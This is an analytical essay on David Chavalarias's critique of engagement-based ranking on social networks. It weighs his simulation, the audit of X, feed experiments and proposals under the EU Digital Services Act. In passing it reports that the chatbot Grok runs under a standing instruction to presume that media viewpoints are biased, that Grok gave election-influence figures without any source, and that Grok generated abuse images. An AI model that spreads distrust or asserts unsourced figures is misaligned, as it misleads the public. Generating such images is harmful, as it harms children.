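# David Chavalarias's proposals for regulating platform algorithms and protecting democratic deliberation

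## Why Chavalarias thinks social networks damage democratic debate

David Chavalarias (born 1975) is a French mathematician who studies how opinions form and spread on social networks. He trained at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, passed the agrégation (the competitive examination for teachers) in mathematics and joined a centre for applied epistemology at the École Polytechnique, according to *David Chavalarias, Toxic Data*, Aboulazm's (2023) introduction to a lecture Chavalarias gave in Morocco. He is now a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and directs the Complex Systems Institute of Paris Île-de-France (ISC-PIF). Its Politoscope project has tracked French political posts on Twitter, now X, since 2016, and his book *Toxic Data* is based on that work. The book first appeared in 2022, and Flammarion published the paperback, Chavalarias's *Toxic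 data* (2023), the following March and reprinted it in 2025. In June 2025 he published *Elon Musk en 50 tweets* (Chavalarias, 2025), about the owner of X.

Chavalarias's thesis in *Toxic Data* is that an industry that depends on selling social influence is incompatible with lasting democracy. He objects to the software that mediates conversations between strangers online, not to the conversations themselves.

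That software is a recommender system, which selects and orders the posts a user sees, usually by learning from past behaviour. The platform records each user's engagement with posts, such as clicks, likes, replies and shares. The system uses those records to estimate which available posts the user is most likely to engage with, puts them at the top of the feed, and adjusts its estimates based on the result. Julien Schuh explains in his June 2026 review, *Les réseaux sociaux, incompatibles avec la démocratie ?*, that the system also passes posts one user liked to that user's contacts, which *Toxic Data* calls "algorithmic contagion".

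Social networks select which messages users see, although most people imagine them working more like e-mail, where recipients read what they are sent. Chavalarias explained this under oath on 10 March 2026, in a hearing that appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026). In his institute's audit of X, about a third of the messages in the feed came from accounts the user had not chosen to follow. A user has time to read about 3% of what followed accounts post, and whoever writes the ranking rule chooses which 3%.

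A newspaper editor makes choices of this kind too, but a bad choice affects only that paper's readers. ISC-PIF's *Socio-Digital Networks as a Research Object* points out that changing a few lines of code on a central server can alter, almost at once, what hundreds of millions of people see, or more than two billion on Facebook. The institute's example is the night of 13 February 2023, when Elon Musk reportedly asked X's engineers to promote his own posts. A wrong setting then filled every user's "For You" feed with them, though nothing serious came of it. If users could choose among many ranking rules, as Chavalarias would like, a broken rule would affect only the people who had picked it.

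### The argument about deliberation

Chavalarias holds that debate requires people to have access to much the same information and to be able to contradict one another openly. In an April 2026 interview, Droits & Libertés' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026), he argues that social networks give users the illusion of taking part in a common debate while information reaches them unevenly, under rules they cannot see. Users end up in what he calls echo chambers, communities of like-minded people whose outlook the recommender reinforces. His complaint about hidden rules is stronger than his complaint about uneven information, since no democracy has ever had a perfectly common stock of information. People have always read different newspapers, but someone who buys a left-wing paper knows its political leaning.

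Chavalarias holds that feeds allocate visibility by criteria unrelated to the quality of the debate. Toxic content (personal attacks, denigration, obscenity) travels further than other posts, so its authors gain followers faster and more easily become influencers. The damage outlasts any single post because hostile authors who have gained large followings bring them to later arguments.

Targeted advertising does a different kind of harm, because it lets advertisers escape what French lawyers call the *principe du contradictoire*, the rule that each side must be able to answer what the other has said. An advertiser who can send separate messages to separate groups may tell one group the opposite of what it tells another without anyone being able to notice. *Toxic Data* describes a similar case from the 2017 French presidential campaign. In Schuh's summary, the American far right aimed memes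 about Islam and immigration at supporters of the conservative François Fillon, and memes about Europe and finance at supporters of the left-wing Jean-Luc Mélenchon. These messages were different but not opposite, and memes cost almost nothing to spread. A ban on targeted advertising would not have stopped them. Speaking to the Assemblée nationale, Chavalarias more directly accused Facebook of letting Russia use its advertising service to target French voters during the most recent European and legislative elections.

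The last premise links the other two to revenue. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people engage more, and still more when it can predict what they will do. *Toxic Data* adds that polarised populations are the most predictable and so the most profitable. Chavalarias told the deputies that the faults he attributes to design need not come from any intention to harm. But the premise holds only if hostile posts do draw more engagement, which his team's simulation and its audit of X address. The argument about advertising could stand without that point.

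### Democracies as transitional regimes

In *Toxic Data*, Chavalarias goes much further and offers what he calls a conjecture: global infrastructures that trade in social influence stabilise totalitarian states and destabilise democracies. He concludes that, as things stand, democracies can only be a transition to illiberal democracy or even totalitarianism, the only forms of government that would be stable in such an economy.

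The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and transitional if the system drifts away permanently. To establish the conjecture, one would have to show that social networks push democracies steadily in one direction, and that courts, elections, the press and new laws are too weak to counteract that push. One would also have to rule out other stable states, such as a democracy that stays acrimonious for decades but remains a democracy.

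The premises about feeds and advertising give reason to expect worse debate and easier manipulation, and perhaps a drift towards whoever exploits both most skilfully. They do not support the full conclusion, because they leave out how strong the opposing forces are. At the same hearing, the political scientist Maud Quessard described one such force, the Brazilian Supreme Court's suspension of X in August 2024. The claim that these infrastructures stabilise totalitarian states also needs separate evidence about surveillance and censorship.

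Chavalarias's own scientific work also gives reason for caution. In his February 2023 lecture, as Aboulazm summarises it, he drew on a model by the mathematician George Pólya. In its simplest version, one draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportion of red balls eventually stabilises at a level that depends largely on chance in the first few draws. Chavalarias concluded that apparent stability can be a temporary product of chance. He warned against believing either that anyone fully controls a complex system or that a single action cannot affect it. This reasoning can show that democracies are fragile, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim about the only regimes they can become.

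Chavalarias's conjecture remains defensible as a conditional warning. The qualifier "as things stand" is important because his whole programme aims to change current conditions. The more modest claim that a market in influence makes democracies easier to destabilise is enough to justify looking for remedies.

### Cardon's objection

The sociologist Dominique Cardon has a different reason for doubting the alarm. In a 2019 article, he argued that critics study how far false news spreads but pay too little attention to how people receive it. Someone may scroll past a false story or share it to mock it, which a count of shares would not show.

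Chavalarias told Droits & Libertés that Cardon is right about reception, that most false stories reach almost nobody, and that false news is not necessarily the main problem. He makes an exception for the rare story that leads to action, such as the belief that Democrats stole the 2020 American election, which contributed to the Capitol riot. His main reply is that most of what feeds promote or demote consists of opinions, slanted statements and speculation about the future, not information. Fact-checkers cannot refute such content. A reader may forget every post about the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and still keep the impression that he does not deserve support.

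Recent French evidence is consistent with this concession. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reported in August that pro-Russian fakes about Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal, ahead of the 2027 presidential election, had received wide media coverage although very few internet users saw them directly. Chavalarias describes a related pattern, the "laundering" of disinformation, in which a false story starts on a network, gains credibility when traditional media repeat it, and returns to the networks to go viral. Coverage that exposes a fake is not laundering in this sense, but it does show the fake to people who would otherwise never have seen it.

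TikTok pour la science's *TikTok a-t-il alimenté les violences de l'automne 2026 ?* (2026) analysed 964,000 videos about that autumn's protests in France, after which the authorities considered suspending TikTok. Videos calling for violence drew at most 0.11% of views on any day. Videos featuring political demands drew 32% of views, humour 31%, anger 28%, and joy, pride or hope 26%. So opinion and feeling did fill the feed, much as Chavalarias maintains, but hostility did not crowd out the rest. However, these view totals do not compare what TikTok promoted with what it might have shown instead, so they cannot settle whether its ranking favours anger.

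Cardon's point about reception applies to opinions as much as to false facts, since a person can read a hundred hostile posts unmoved. Chavalarias therefore needs evidence that feeds change people's opinions, and he cites an experiment in which people used X's recommender for seven weeks. His accounts of the results differ. In the interview he says that hostility to Zelensky rose by 7.4% on average, whereas he told the deputies that 5 to 7% of participants changed their opinion on some issue. These are different quantities, and the second is much easier to turn into a claim about elections.

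### Collective intelligence and the Grok example

Chavalarias's criticism of social networks rests on the idea, set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Amplification for Collective Intelligence*, that a healthy public sphere lets a democracy draw on the collective intelligence of its citizens. According to Aboulazm's summary of the lecture, he worries that digital infrastructures strengthen social influence and make people's behaviour more correlated, and hence more predictable and less spontaneous.

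Averaging many people's judgements improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. If a million people's errors are independent, they almost cancel out in the average. But if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error of the average never falls below about a third of a single person's error (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32), however many people are added. A ranking rule that pushes everybody's judgements in the same direction would produce this kind of correlation. Feeds are personal, though, so part of their effect differs from user to user, and how much is shared has to be measured.

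Chavalarias sees the recommender as a form of artificial intelligence that influences opinion on a large scale. It learns what people respond to, and what it shows them shapes how they see the world and whom they associate with. Their resulting behaviour becomes its new data. This also makes the system hard to study, because it partly causes the behaviour it learns from.

*Toward a Research Agenda on Digital Media and Humanity Well-Being* (2023), the European research roadmap Chavalarias coordinated, is much more tentative than *Toxic Data*. Its abstract refers to "unknown unknowns" whose effects will appear only with time, which is hard to reconcile with a conjecture about where all democracies are heading. The roadmap aims to set a research agenda and recommend directions for policy and design, on subjects from mental health to the health of democracies. More than forty researchers from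 fourteen countries contributed. According to ISC-PIF's *Get the EU Roadmap 2023*, the European Commission funded the project, which ran from May 2021 to March 2023. Chavalarias's institute sometimes dates the roadmap to 2024, but the catalogue date is 8 May 2023.

By March 2026 he was applying the same reasoning to chatbots. Grok, the chatbot built into X, has published tens of millions of posts and replies there, and its answers are governed by a public standing instruction. Chavalarias told the Assemblée nationale that this instruction directs Grok to assume that any subjective viewpoint expressed by a media outlet is biased. He called this an editorial line that spreads distrust of the media across Grok's whole audience.

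As further support, he said he had asked Grok that morning how it interpreted the instruction. According to the answer, the instruction reversed the burden of proof, so that media were presumed biased rather than neutral until shown otherwise. The answer also suggested that, with 300 to 800 million users, a 5 to 15% shift in how people perceive facts could change elections. Chavalarias cautioned the deputies to treat this as the output of a language model, but he thought it contained some truth.

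The instruction is evidence of what X's engineers wanted, and anyone can read it. Grok's commentary adds very little, because a language model has no measurements of its own influence on voters and the answer doesn't explain where the figures come from. The commentary also reads too much into the instruction, which concerns *subjective viewpoints* in the media. Such viewpoints are arguably slanted by definition, but Grok treats the instruction as a presumption against the media in general. A better test would be to ask Grok the same questions with and without the instruction and compare the answers, though this would measure only what Grok writes, not what its readers come to believe.

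### The owners of the platforms

Schuh, a professor of literature at Paris Nanterre, admires *Toxic Data* but has two main complaints. The book relies heavily on Twitter, where journalists are heavily overrepresented, so some of its conclusions may hold only there. It also neglects how owners manipulate their own platforms, most obviously Musk's X. That gap is largely due to timing, since the edition dated 2025 is of a book first published in 2022, the year Musk bought Twitter.

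Chavalarias has since told the Assemblée nationale that some owners now openly treat their networks as political weapons, and that Musk had posted about wanting to force-feed users his ideas during Donald Trump's campaign. He also described a strategy that worries him more than ordinary lawbreaking, in which a company breaks the law fast enough to sway public opinion, and the resulting political change then brings it a pardon or a new law. He said secret collusion between platforms and parties is difficult to prove, and he claimed only a clear convergence of interests.

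This does more than update *Toxic Data*, which blames a business model. An owner who sacrifices his platform's credibility for politics may not be following a business model at all. Schuh suggests that such platforms now sell control over public speech more than social influence. A regulator can ask a company to rank posts by something other than engagement, but an owner with political aims can change the ranking back overnight. Chavalarias said he launched HelloQuitteX, a campaign to help people leave X, because he expected Musk to put himself above the law.

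## What the evidence shows about ranking for engagement

Chavalarias's case depends on the claims that hostile posts draw more engagement and that ranking rules then spread them. Outsiders can't test this directly on a real platform because they can't change its ranking rule. For *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023) therefore built a simulated Twitter in which they could change the rule.

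### The simulation

The simulated users, or agents, each hold a political opinion, which is a position on a circle numbered from −1 to +1, with the two ends meeting. A circle suits French politics on Twitter better than a line because anti-system activists link the far left to the far right. Each simulated day runs as follows:

1. The ranker takes the previous day's posts from the accounts an agent follows and puts those the agent is most likely to share at the top.
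2. The agent scrolls and stops to read some posts, more often negative ones.
3. The agent shares some of what it has read. The probability of sharing falls roughly exponentially as the author's opinion gets further from the agent's own.
4. Sharing a post moves the agent's opinion towards the author's.
5. If an agent has read too much that it disagrees with from one account, it unfollows that account and follows a random contact of its contacts.

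When agent *i* shares a post by agent *j*, its opinion *o*ᵢ becomes *o*ᵢ + λᵢ(*o*ⱼ − *o*ᵢ), where λᵢ measures how easily others influence the agent. (The preprint misprints the bracket as *o*ⱼ − *o*ⱼ, which would always be zero.) Reading a post without sharing it does not change the agent's opinion. For example, an agent with opinion 0.2 and λ = 0.1 that shares a post by an agent with opinion 0.6 moves to 0.24.

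Most of the model's numbers come from real accounts. The team had a database of 500 million political tweets from 2016 to 2022, and took rates of posting and sharing from the 110,000 most active users of autumn 2021. To measure negativity, they ran a language model over 190,000 tweets by 500 users. They found the update rule by searching many formulas for the one that best fitted users' movements. After 30 simulated days, more than three quarters of the fitted opinions were within 0.05 of the observed ones.

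That fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the team inferred people's opinions from whom they retweet. A user who starts retweeting someone therefore moves closer to that person on the map almost by definition, even if the user's opinions haven't changed.

The unfollowing rule is also partly guesswork. An agent's disagreement with an account builds up with each post it reads and fades by a tenth a day, and the agent unfollows when the total passes 0.5. With these settings, an agent that reads one post a day from an account whose opinion differs from its own by only 0.1 unfollows it on the eighth day. Such agents will quickly form like-minded groups under any ranker. The team reports that other settings gave qualitatively similar results.

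### Four ranking rules compared

The team compared chronological order with three machine-learning rankers, all trained to predict shares but given different inputs. Their main measure was the algorithmic negativity bias, the proportion of negative posts in a user's feed divided by the proportion among all posts by the accounts the user follows. The ranker with negativity inputs averaged 1.26, which means that if 30% of followed accounts' posts were negative, 37.8% of the posts in the feed would be. The table gives the results of a one-month simulation that started from the real network of autumn 2021.

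| Ranker | Inputs | Average negativity ratio | Range of opinion within communities | Users with a ratio above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Time of posting | About 1 | Wider | 3.1% |
| Negativity | Whether the post is negative; how often the user shares negative posts | 1.26 | Same as chronological | 2.6% |
| Popularity | Shares of the post; the author's average shares; how often the user shares that author | Above 1, below 1.26 | Narrower | 2.6% |
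| Both | All of the above | Above 1, below 1.26 | Narrower | 3.6% |

The negativity inputs raised exposure to negative posts most, and the popularity inputs raised fragmentation. However, "popularity" is a misleading name for one of those inputs, which measures the user's own habit of sharing the author's posts. That input was by far the most informative, so the fragmentation may come mainly from personalisation. That possibility weakens the paper's suggestion that regulators should consider banning some inputs, for which it gives popularity as an example.

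The abstract of the journal version, *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2024), states that engagement ranking overexposes users to negative content by "up to 300% for some of them". This figure describes extreme users, and the average ratio of 1.26 is a much better measure of what ranking does. The last column of the table shows that chronological order, which does not favour any type of content, left 3.1% of users with a ratio above 3.5, more than the negativity ranker did. Chance probably explains many of these cases. Suppose 2% of the posts by the accounts someone follows are negative, and the person reads 50 posts. On average, one of those posts will be negative, but about 2% of the time four or more will be, giving a ratio of at least 4.

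The team ran a second simulation for two months, with 25,000 agents on an artificial network, to see who becomes influential. Agents that posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most-shared 1% of agents as in the whole population. Under the three trained rankers, agents that never posted anything negative disappeared from that top 1%. But chronological order also favoured negative authors significantly, because agents stop to read negative posts and then share them. So part of the advantage that Chavalarias attributes to ranking comes from readers and the share button, and a chronological feed would not remove it.

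Both abstracts describe these influential agents as "toxic", but posts in the model can only be negative, not toxic. The two are very different, since news of an earthquake is negative without attacking anyone.

### Whether the harm is necessary

Both versions conclude that rankers that seek solely to maximise engagement necessarily overexpose users to negative content and polarise opinion. In the model, overexposure appeared as soon as agents had any bias towards negative posts, and its size hardly depended on how strong the bias was. The result is useful, but it follows closely from the assumptions. If agents read negative posts more often, they share them more often, and a ranker that predicts shares will learn to promote them.

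A simulation can show what follows from its rules. "Necessarily" would apply to a real platform only if its users engaged more with negative posts in the way the platform rewards, and if the platform rewarded nothing else. The team's own audit gives reason to doubt that either condition holds.

### The audit of X

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, recruited volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter. The volunteers installed a browser extension called Horus, which recorded the posts that appeared on their desktop screens. The team compared these with the posts published by the accounts the volunteers followed, which it downloaded separately. An amplification of 50% means that a type of post's share of the feed is 50% larger than its share of everything those accounts posted. Amplification equals the simulation's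 ratio minus 1.

About 2.2% of the posts by followed accounts were toxic. Between 14 January and 7 February 2023, the feed amplified these by 48.7% (95% confidence interval 37.6 to 60.8%). That raises their share to about 3.3%, or roughly one more toxic post in every hundred, an increase a user might not notice in one sitting.

The feed amplified negative posts in general by only 5.8%, compared with 26% for the simulation's negativity ranker. The two studies used different sentiment classifiers and covered different periods, so their figures need not match exactly, but the real system evidently amplified negativity much less than the simulated one. Toxic posts received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other posts, but 10 to 20% fewer retweets and quotes. A real ranker trained to predict only shares, as the simulated one was, might therefore have demoted toxic posts, so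 the harm depends on which kind of engagement a platform rewards.

The audit found that X's feed almost entirely suppressed the posts with the very highest reply rates and doubled the share of posts from the smallest accounts, so X did not simply promote whatever drew the most engagement. Twitter's published code contains many hand-written rules of this sort alongside its learned predictions.

The evidence on echo chambers is mixed. Posts from a user's own small community appeared about twice as often as their share of the total would predict. The feed promoted like-minded accounts for left-wing volunteers. For the 33 centre-right volunteers, it demoted like-minded accounts by 24% and promoted accounts further to the right by 88%. Posts from accounts that volunteers did not follow were more politically varied than posts from accounts they followed. The amplification figures cover only followed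 accounts, because there is no obvious pool of posts to compare the others with.

The volunteers chose to take part, and the extension missed phones entirely. The team accordingly does not extend its findings to all Twitter users.

Chavalarias told the Assemblée nationale that the bias towards toxic posts rose from 32% to 49% after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk's changes caused the increase. ISC-PIF also presents the rise as a consequence of the takeover. Both figures come from this audit, which measured 32% for 101 volunteers between 9 December 2022 and 9 January 2023, and 49% in the following period. But Musk had completed the purchase on 27 October 2022 (Fortune, 2022), so both measurements date from his ownership, and the audit has no figure from before the purchase to compare them with.

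There may still have been a rise during his first months. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, but a rough calculation that treats the groups as independent puts the difference just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. A change in who volunteered could also have produced this difference. There is a proper before-and-after comparison for what people posted. Scimex's *After Elon Musk took over, hate speech increased on X (Twitter)* reports that the rate of hate speech was about 50% higher for several months after the purchase than before, although the spike began just before the sale. This increase concerns users and moderation, so it cannot show that the ranker became more favourable to hostile posts.

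### The experiment on X's feed

Testing whether a feed changes people's minds requires an experiment, because an audit can show only what the feed promotes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

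Among the people who started on the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithm ended up more conservative on several questions than those who stayed put:

- They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Zelensky (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.0).
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2).
- They were 4.7 points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7).

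Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had started with it on. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between their feelings about their own party and the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations, and people who were switched to it began following more conservative activists. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed differ from others in ways the survey did not capture.

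The experiment is good evidence for Chavalarias's general claim that a ranking rule can shift political opinion. It is much weaker evidence for his account of how this happens, because it did not test exposure to toxic posts and found no rise in hostility between parties. It also does not separate the effect of pursuing engagement from that of the owner's preferences, though a rightward tilt existed before Musk bought Twitter. *Toxic Data*, as Schuh summarises it, reports that in 2020 Twitter gave posts by Les Républicains, the French conservative party, more than 2.5 times the audience they would have had under neutral distribution.

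### From opinions to elections

Chavalarias described the paper's result more accurately to the deputies than to Droits & Libertés. The 7.4% rise in hostility to Zelensky he gave Droits & Libertés was a difference between 33.4% and 40.9% of participants, which is 7.4 percentage points before rounding and a relative increase of about 22%. The 5 to 7% he gave the deputies fairly describes the Zelensky and Trump results, but only for people newly exposed to the algorithm. The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so they compared two groups and did not observe individuals changing their minds.

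He also told the deputies that the algorithm could change the opinions of up to 15% of independent voters. The article contains no such figure. Its main subgroup analysis combines independents with Republicans, and the effect is concentrated in that combined group. According to the article, however, the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If independents were as common among initial users of the chronological feed as in the whole sample, fewer than 400 of those users were independents, and any estimate for them would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

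Chavalarias then argued that, with 32 million regular users on X, influencing 15% of the undecided would roughly match the popular-vote gap between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The arithmetic is plausible on his assumptions. If 32% of those users are independents, as in the experiment, 15% of the independents is about 1.5 million people. If all of them voted and switched sides, the margin would move by about 3 million votes, more than Trump's lead of about 2.3 million.

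But the experiment did not measure votes. The lack of any effect on partisanship suggests that many people who came to think less of Zelensky would still vote as before. The effect also appeared only in people who had been using the chronological feed. If they make up 24% of X's 32 million users, a shift of 7.4 points means about 570,000 people with a worse opinion of Zelensky. They would be spread across a country that elects its president state by state.

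However, most users had already spent months or years with the algorithm when the experiment began. If the algorithm's effects last, it may have changed their opinions long before then, and turning it off for seven weeks could not reveal that. The experiment therefore does not rule out a large influence on elections, but it gives no estimate of one.

### Other experiments on feeds

The best-known earlier evidence pointed the other way. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. The null result for turning the algorithm off on X is consistent with this. These results weaken the case that a chronological feed would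 undo the damage, but they provide little evidence about how the algorithm affected people when they first encountered it.

The best support for Chavalarias's explanation, in which hostile posts make people more hostile, comes from a 2025 experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. The researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes up or down. According to Northeastern University's *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, one week was enough to shift partisan feeling by an amount that usually takes three years, about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a scale on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España thought this helped to reconcile the earlier results, since experiments that changed only the ideological mix of a feed often had little effect.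 The effect seems to depend on a specific category of hostile political content. However, because the researchers themselves changed how much of this content people saw, the experiment doesn't show how much hostility X's own ranking adds.

Other researchers have studied whether a different ranking rule would be better. During the 2024 American presidential election, William Brady and colleagues compared an engagement-based algorithm with one that reduces the influence of the loudest users. Kellogg Insight describes the result as a calmer and more enjoyable experience. Bouchaud and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users were less likely to prefer the political posts chosen by engagement ranking to those in a chronological feed. This finding weakens the common defence that platforms only give people what they want.

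Larooij and Törnberg (2025) are more pessimistic. They used language models to play the users of a simulated platform, which developed partisan echo chambers and a small influential elite, and amplified extreme voices. They tried six remedies, including chronological feeds and "bridging" algorithms, which promote posts that appeal across political divides. The improvements were modest, and some outcomes got worse. They suspect the cause is how impulsive sharing shapes who follows whom, which fits the finding by Chavalarias and colleagues that negative authors gain influence even in chronological order. Artificial users may not behave like people, a caution that also applies to Chavalarias's simulation.

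### Twitter and public opinion

Schuh's doubt about whether Twitter represents public opinion applies to these studies as well as to *Toxic Data*. The simulation bases its users' behaviour on very active accounts in French political debate. The audit followed self-selected desktop users, and the experiment studied Americans who visited X at least several times a month. Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects in people who use X less. None of these groups resembles the electorate, and results from X may not hold on TikTok or Instagram, where the posts and ranking rules are different.

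Chavalarias's partial answer, given to Droits & Libertés, is that social networks have the most effect in combination with traditional media, which carry ideas from one online community to others. If so, a network that many journalists use could influence many people who never open it. But Schuh also points out that the book doesn't examine how Twitter interacts with other media, and none of the studies here measures this indirect influence. X has since closed free access to its data, so the original work would be hard for other researchers to repeat.

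## Auditing, data access and sanctions under the Digital Services Act

Chavalarias told the Assemblée nationale that the answer to electoral interference was simply to apply existing laws. He meant above all the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU regulation that sets the duties of online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules itself and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

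### How the DSA handles systemic risk

The DSA does not tell platforms how to rank posts. It makes each company look for the harm its own service could do and reduce it, and gives outsiders some means of checking:

- Under Article 34, the platform assesses its systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.
- Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing its recommender system.
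- Under Article 37, an independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks its compliance every year.
- Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and explanations of how the algorithms work, and researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain data to study systemic risks.

A systemic risk is a harm that arises from the design or use of a very large platform. Article 34 lists illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, harm to health and minors, and "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Chavalarias relies mainly on the last. ISC-PIF argues that only the company can foresee a fault that would reach all its users at once, because business secrecy hides the system from everyone else.

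Article 34 supports him this far, since it requires platforms to consider how their recommender systems contribute to each risk. Showing that a particular ranker harms civic discourse is harder. His team's audit measured what X's ranker promotes, but not how that affects public debate. Opinions did change in the experiment on X's feed, but a change of opinion is not in itself a harm.

Article 34 also leaves the first assessment of risk to the company. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its network. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok generated at least 23,000 such images. The best argument for outside audits is that a company that can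 overlook such a risk is unlikely to volunteer that its ranking rule damages democracy.

### Code, parameters and data

Chavalarias wants auditors to have a ranking algorithm's parameters as well as its code. He compares the parameters to income tax rates. Everyone may know that the rate depends on the income bracket, but nobody can tell whether the system favours the rich or the poor without the percentages. X has published code at various times, but he told the deputies that it was useless to his team without the parameters, and that nobody knew whether it was complete.

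The same is true of a simple ranker that scores each post by adding *a* times the chance of a repost to *b* times the chance of a reply. Suppose a courteous post has a 3% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply, while a hostile post has a 2% chance of a repost and a 3% chance of a reply. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the courteous post ranks first, with a score of 0.10 against 0.09. With the same code but *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the hostile post ranks first, with 0.11 against 0.06.

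Chavalarias also wants to see the inputs and outputs, meaning the posts in circulation and what the platform does with them. In the tax example, a survey of taxpayers would show whether the authorities apply the published rates. Before Musk bought Twitter, its data was open enough for this kind of monitoring.

The tax comparison works less well for a modern ranker because it may have billions of learned parameters, and nobody can read a political preference off them as one reads a tax rate. Auditors would have to run the system on test cases or study its real output, so the inputs and outputs matter more than the parameters, as Chavalarias himself said. They are also the most sensitive part, because they include what individual people read and like. The strongest objection to his demand is therefore about privacy, and it concerns how auditors get access more than whether they should. Auditors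 could work on the company's premises or in a secure environment and take away only totals.

The Commission's detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base (Ireland, for X) decides whether to send the company a formal request. Researchers can ask the company directly for public data.

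Chavalarias told the deputies in March 2026 that he and several colleagues had requested access without success. He did not say when he had applied or by which route, so it is impossible to judge from his experience whether the new rules work. He also cited researchers who asked X for data when Musk was supporting the far-right AfD in Germany but did not get access in time. Their request predated the new rules, but it illustrates why speed matters, since researchers need the data before a vote to give a warning in time.

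### Ranking inputs and business secrecy

Chavalarias and his co-authors also suggest that regulators examine the data companies feed to their rankers, and perhaps ban the use of some of it. The idea comes from their simulation, in which different inputs produced different harms. If a ranker has no data on whether a user tends to share negative posts, it cannot use that tendency to choose what to show them.

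A ranker that is barred from using negativity as an input can still exploit it indirectly, as the popularity ranker did in the simulation, because popularity partly reflected negativity. A real ranker has thousands of such clues, including the text itself, and a ban on one input would leave the others. Regulators would do better to limit the result, such as how far a feed may amplify personal attacks, and let the company decide how to comply. Such a limit would require the access to outputs that Chavalarias asks for, and somebody would have to decide which posts count as attacks.

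His demand to limit business secrecy is easier to defend. Companies object that rivals could copy a published ranker and that spammers and propagandists could learn to exploit it. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't apply to confidential inspection. The DSA already takes this approach. A platform may ask a regulator to amend a researcher's request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. A platform therefore cannot lawfully block access just by invoking secrecy, though one that ignores the law can still do so.

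### Social networks as publishers

Chavalarias told the deputies that social networks are publishers and should be subject to publishers' rules. He reasons that a company makes editorial choices when it decides which posts a user sees, even if software carries out those choices.

European law generally treats a social network as a host, which is not liable for what users post unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that recommending videos according to users' profiles does not by itself give a company that knowledge. French magistrates may test this principle, since some were considering whether to treat X as co-author of its users' offences, according to press reports relayed by Godard (2026) in *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*.

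Under full liability, a platform such as X would risk prosecution for every post. Unlike a newspaper, it cannot read everything before publication, so it would delete anything doubtful, including much lawful speech.

Robin Berjon, a technologist who spoke at the same hearing, offered a better version of the proposal. He agreed that networks with recommender systems are editorial media, but said automated recommendation should not necessarily carry the same liability as a newsroom that checks every text. He would apply other rules to these networks, particularly on ownership concentration and participation in political campaigns. His example was a blogger who had complained that Instagram kept showing him the politician Sarah Knafo, whom he neither followed nor supported. French broadcasters already have to balance candidates' airtime during campaigns. A similar rule for feeds would have to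 count views across all users, because each user sees something different, but it would hold the company responsible for how it ranks posts rather than for what other people write in them.

### Suspension until compliance

Chavalarias thinks fines are too small. He told the deputies that some technology companies break the law so quickly that their gains exceed the eventual penalty. He therefore wants authorities to have the courage to suspend offending platforms until they correct the problem. He thought suspension was warranted when Facebook sold political advertising to Russia during French elections, and when X and others refused to let researchers assess systemic risks. He said the law would allow suspension in the Facebook case.

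The DSA allows suspension, but only under the very narrow conditions of Article 51. The regulator must have exhausted its other powers, and the infringement must continue and cause serious harm that no other European or national power can prevent. Before going to court, the regulator must also require the company's management to adopt a plan to end the infringement. If that fails, and the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the regulator may ask a court to restrict access for four weeks. The court may allow extensions. For X or Facebook, the Commission would have to ask the Irish regulator, which would then go to an Irish court.

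Neither of Chavalarias's examples seems to meet this test. Refusing data to researchers breaks the DSA but does not threaten anyone's life, and it would be hard to argue that political advertising does. The images of child abuse produced by Grok come much closer. Article 70 might suit his purpose better, because it lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it has finished an investigation. The Commission could, for example, order a company to stop selling a type of advertisement during a campaign.

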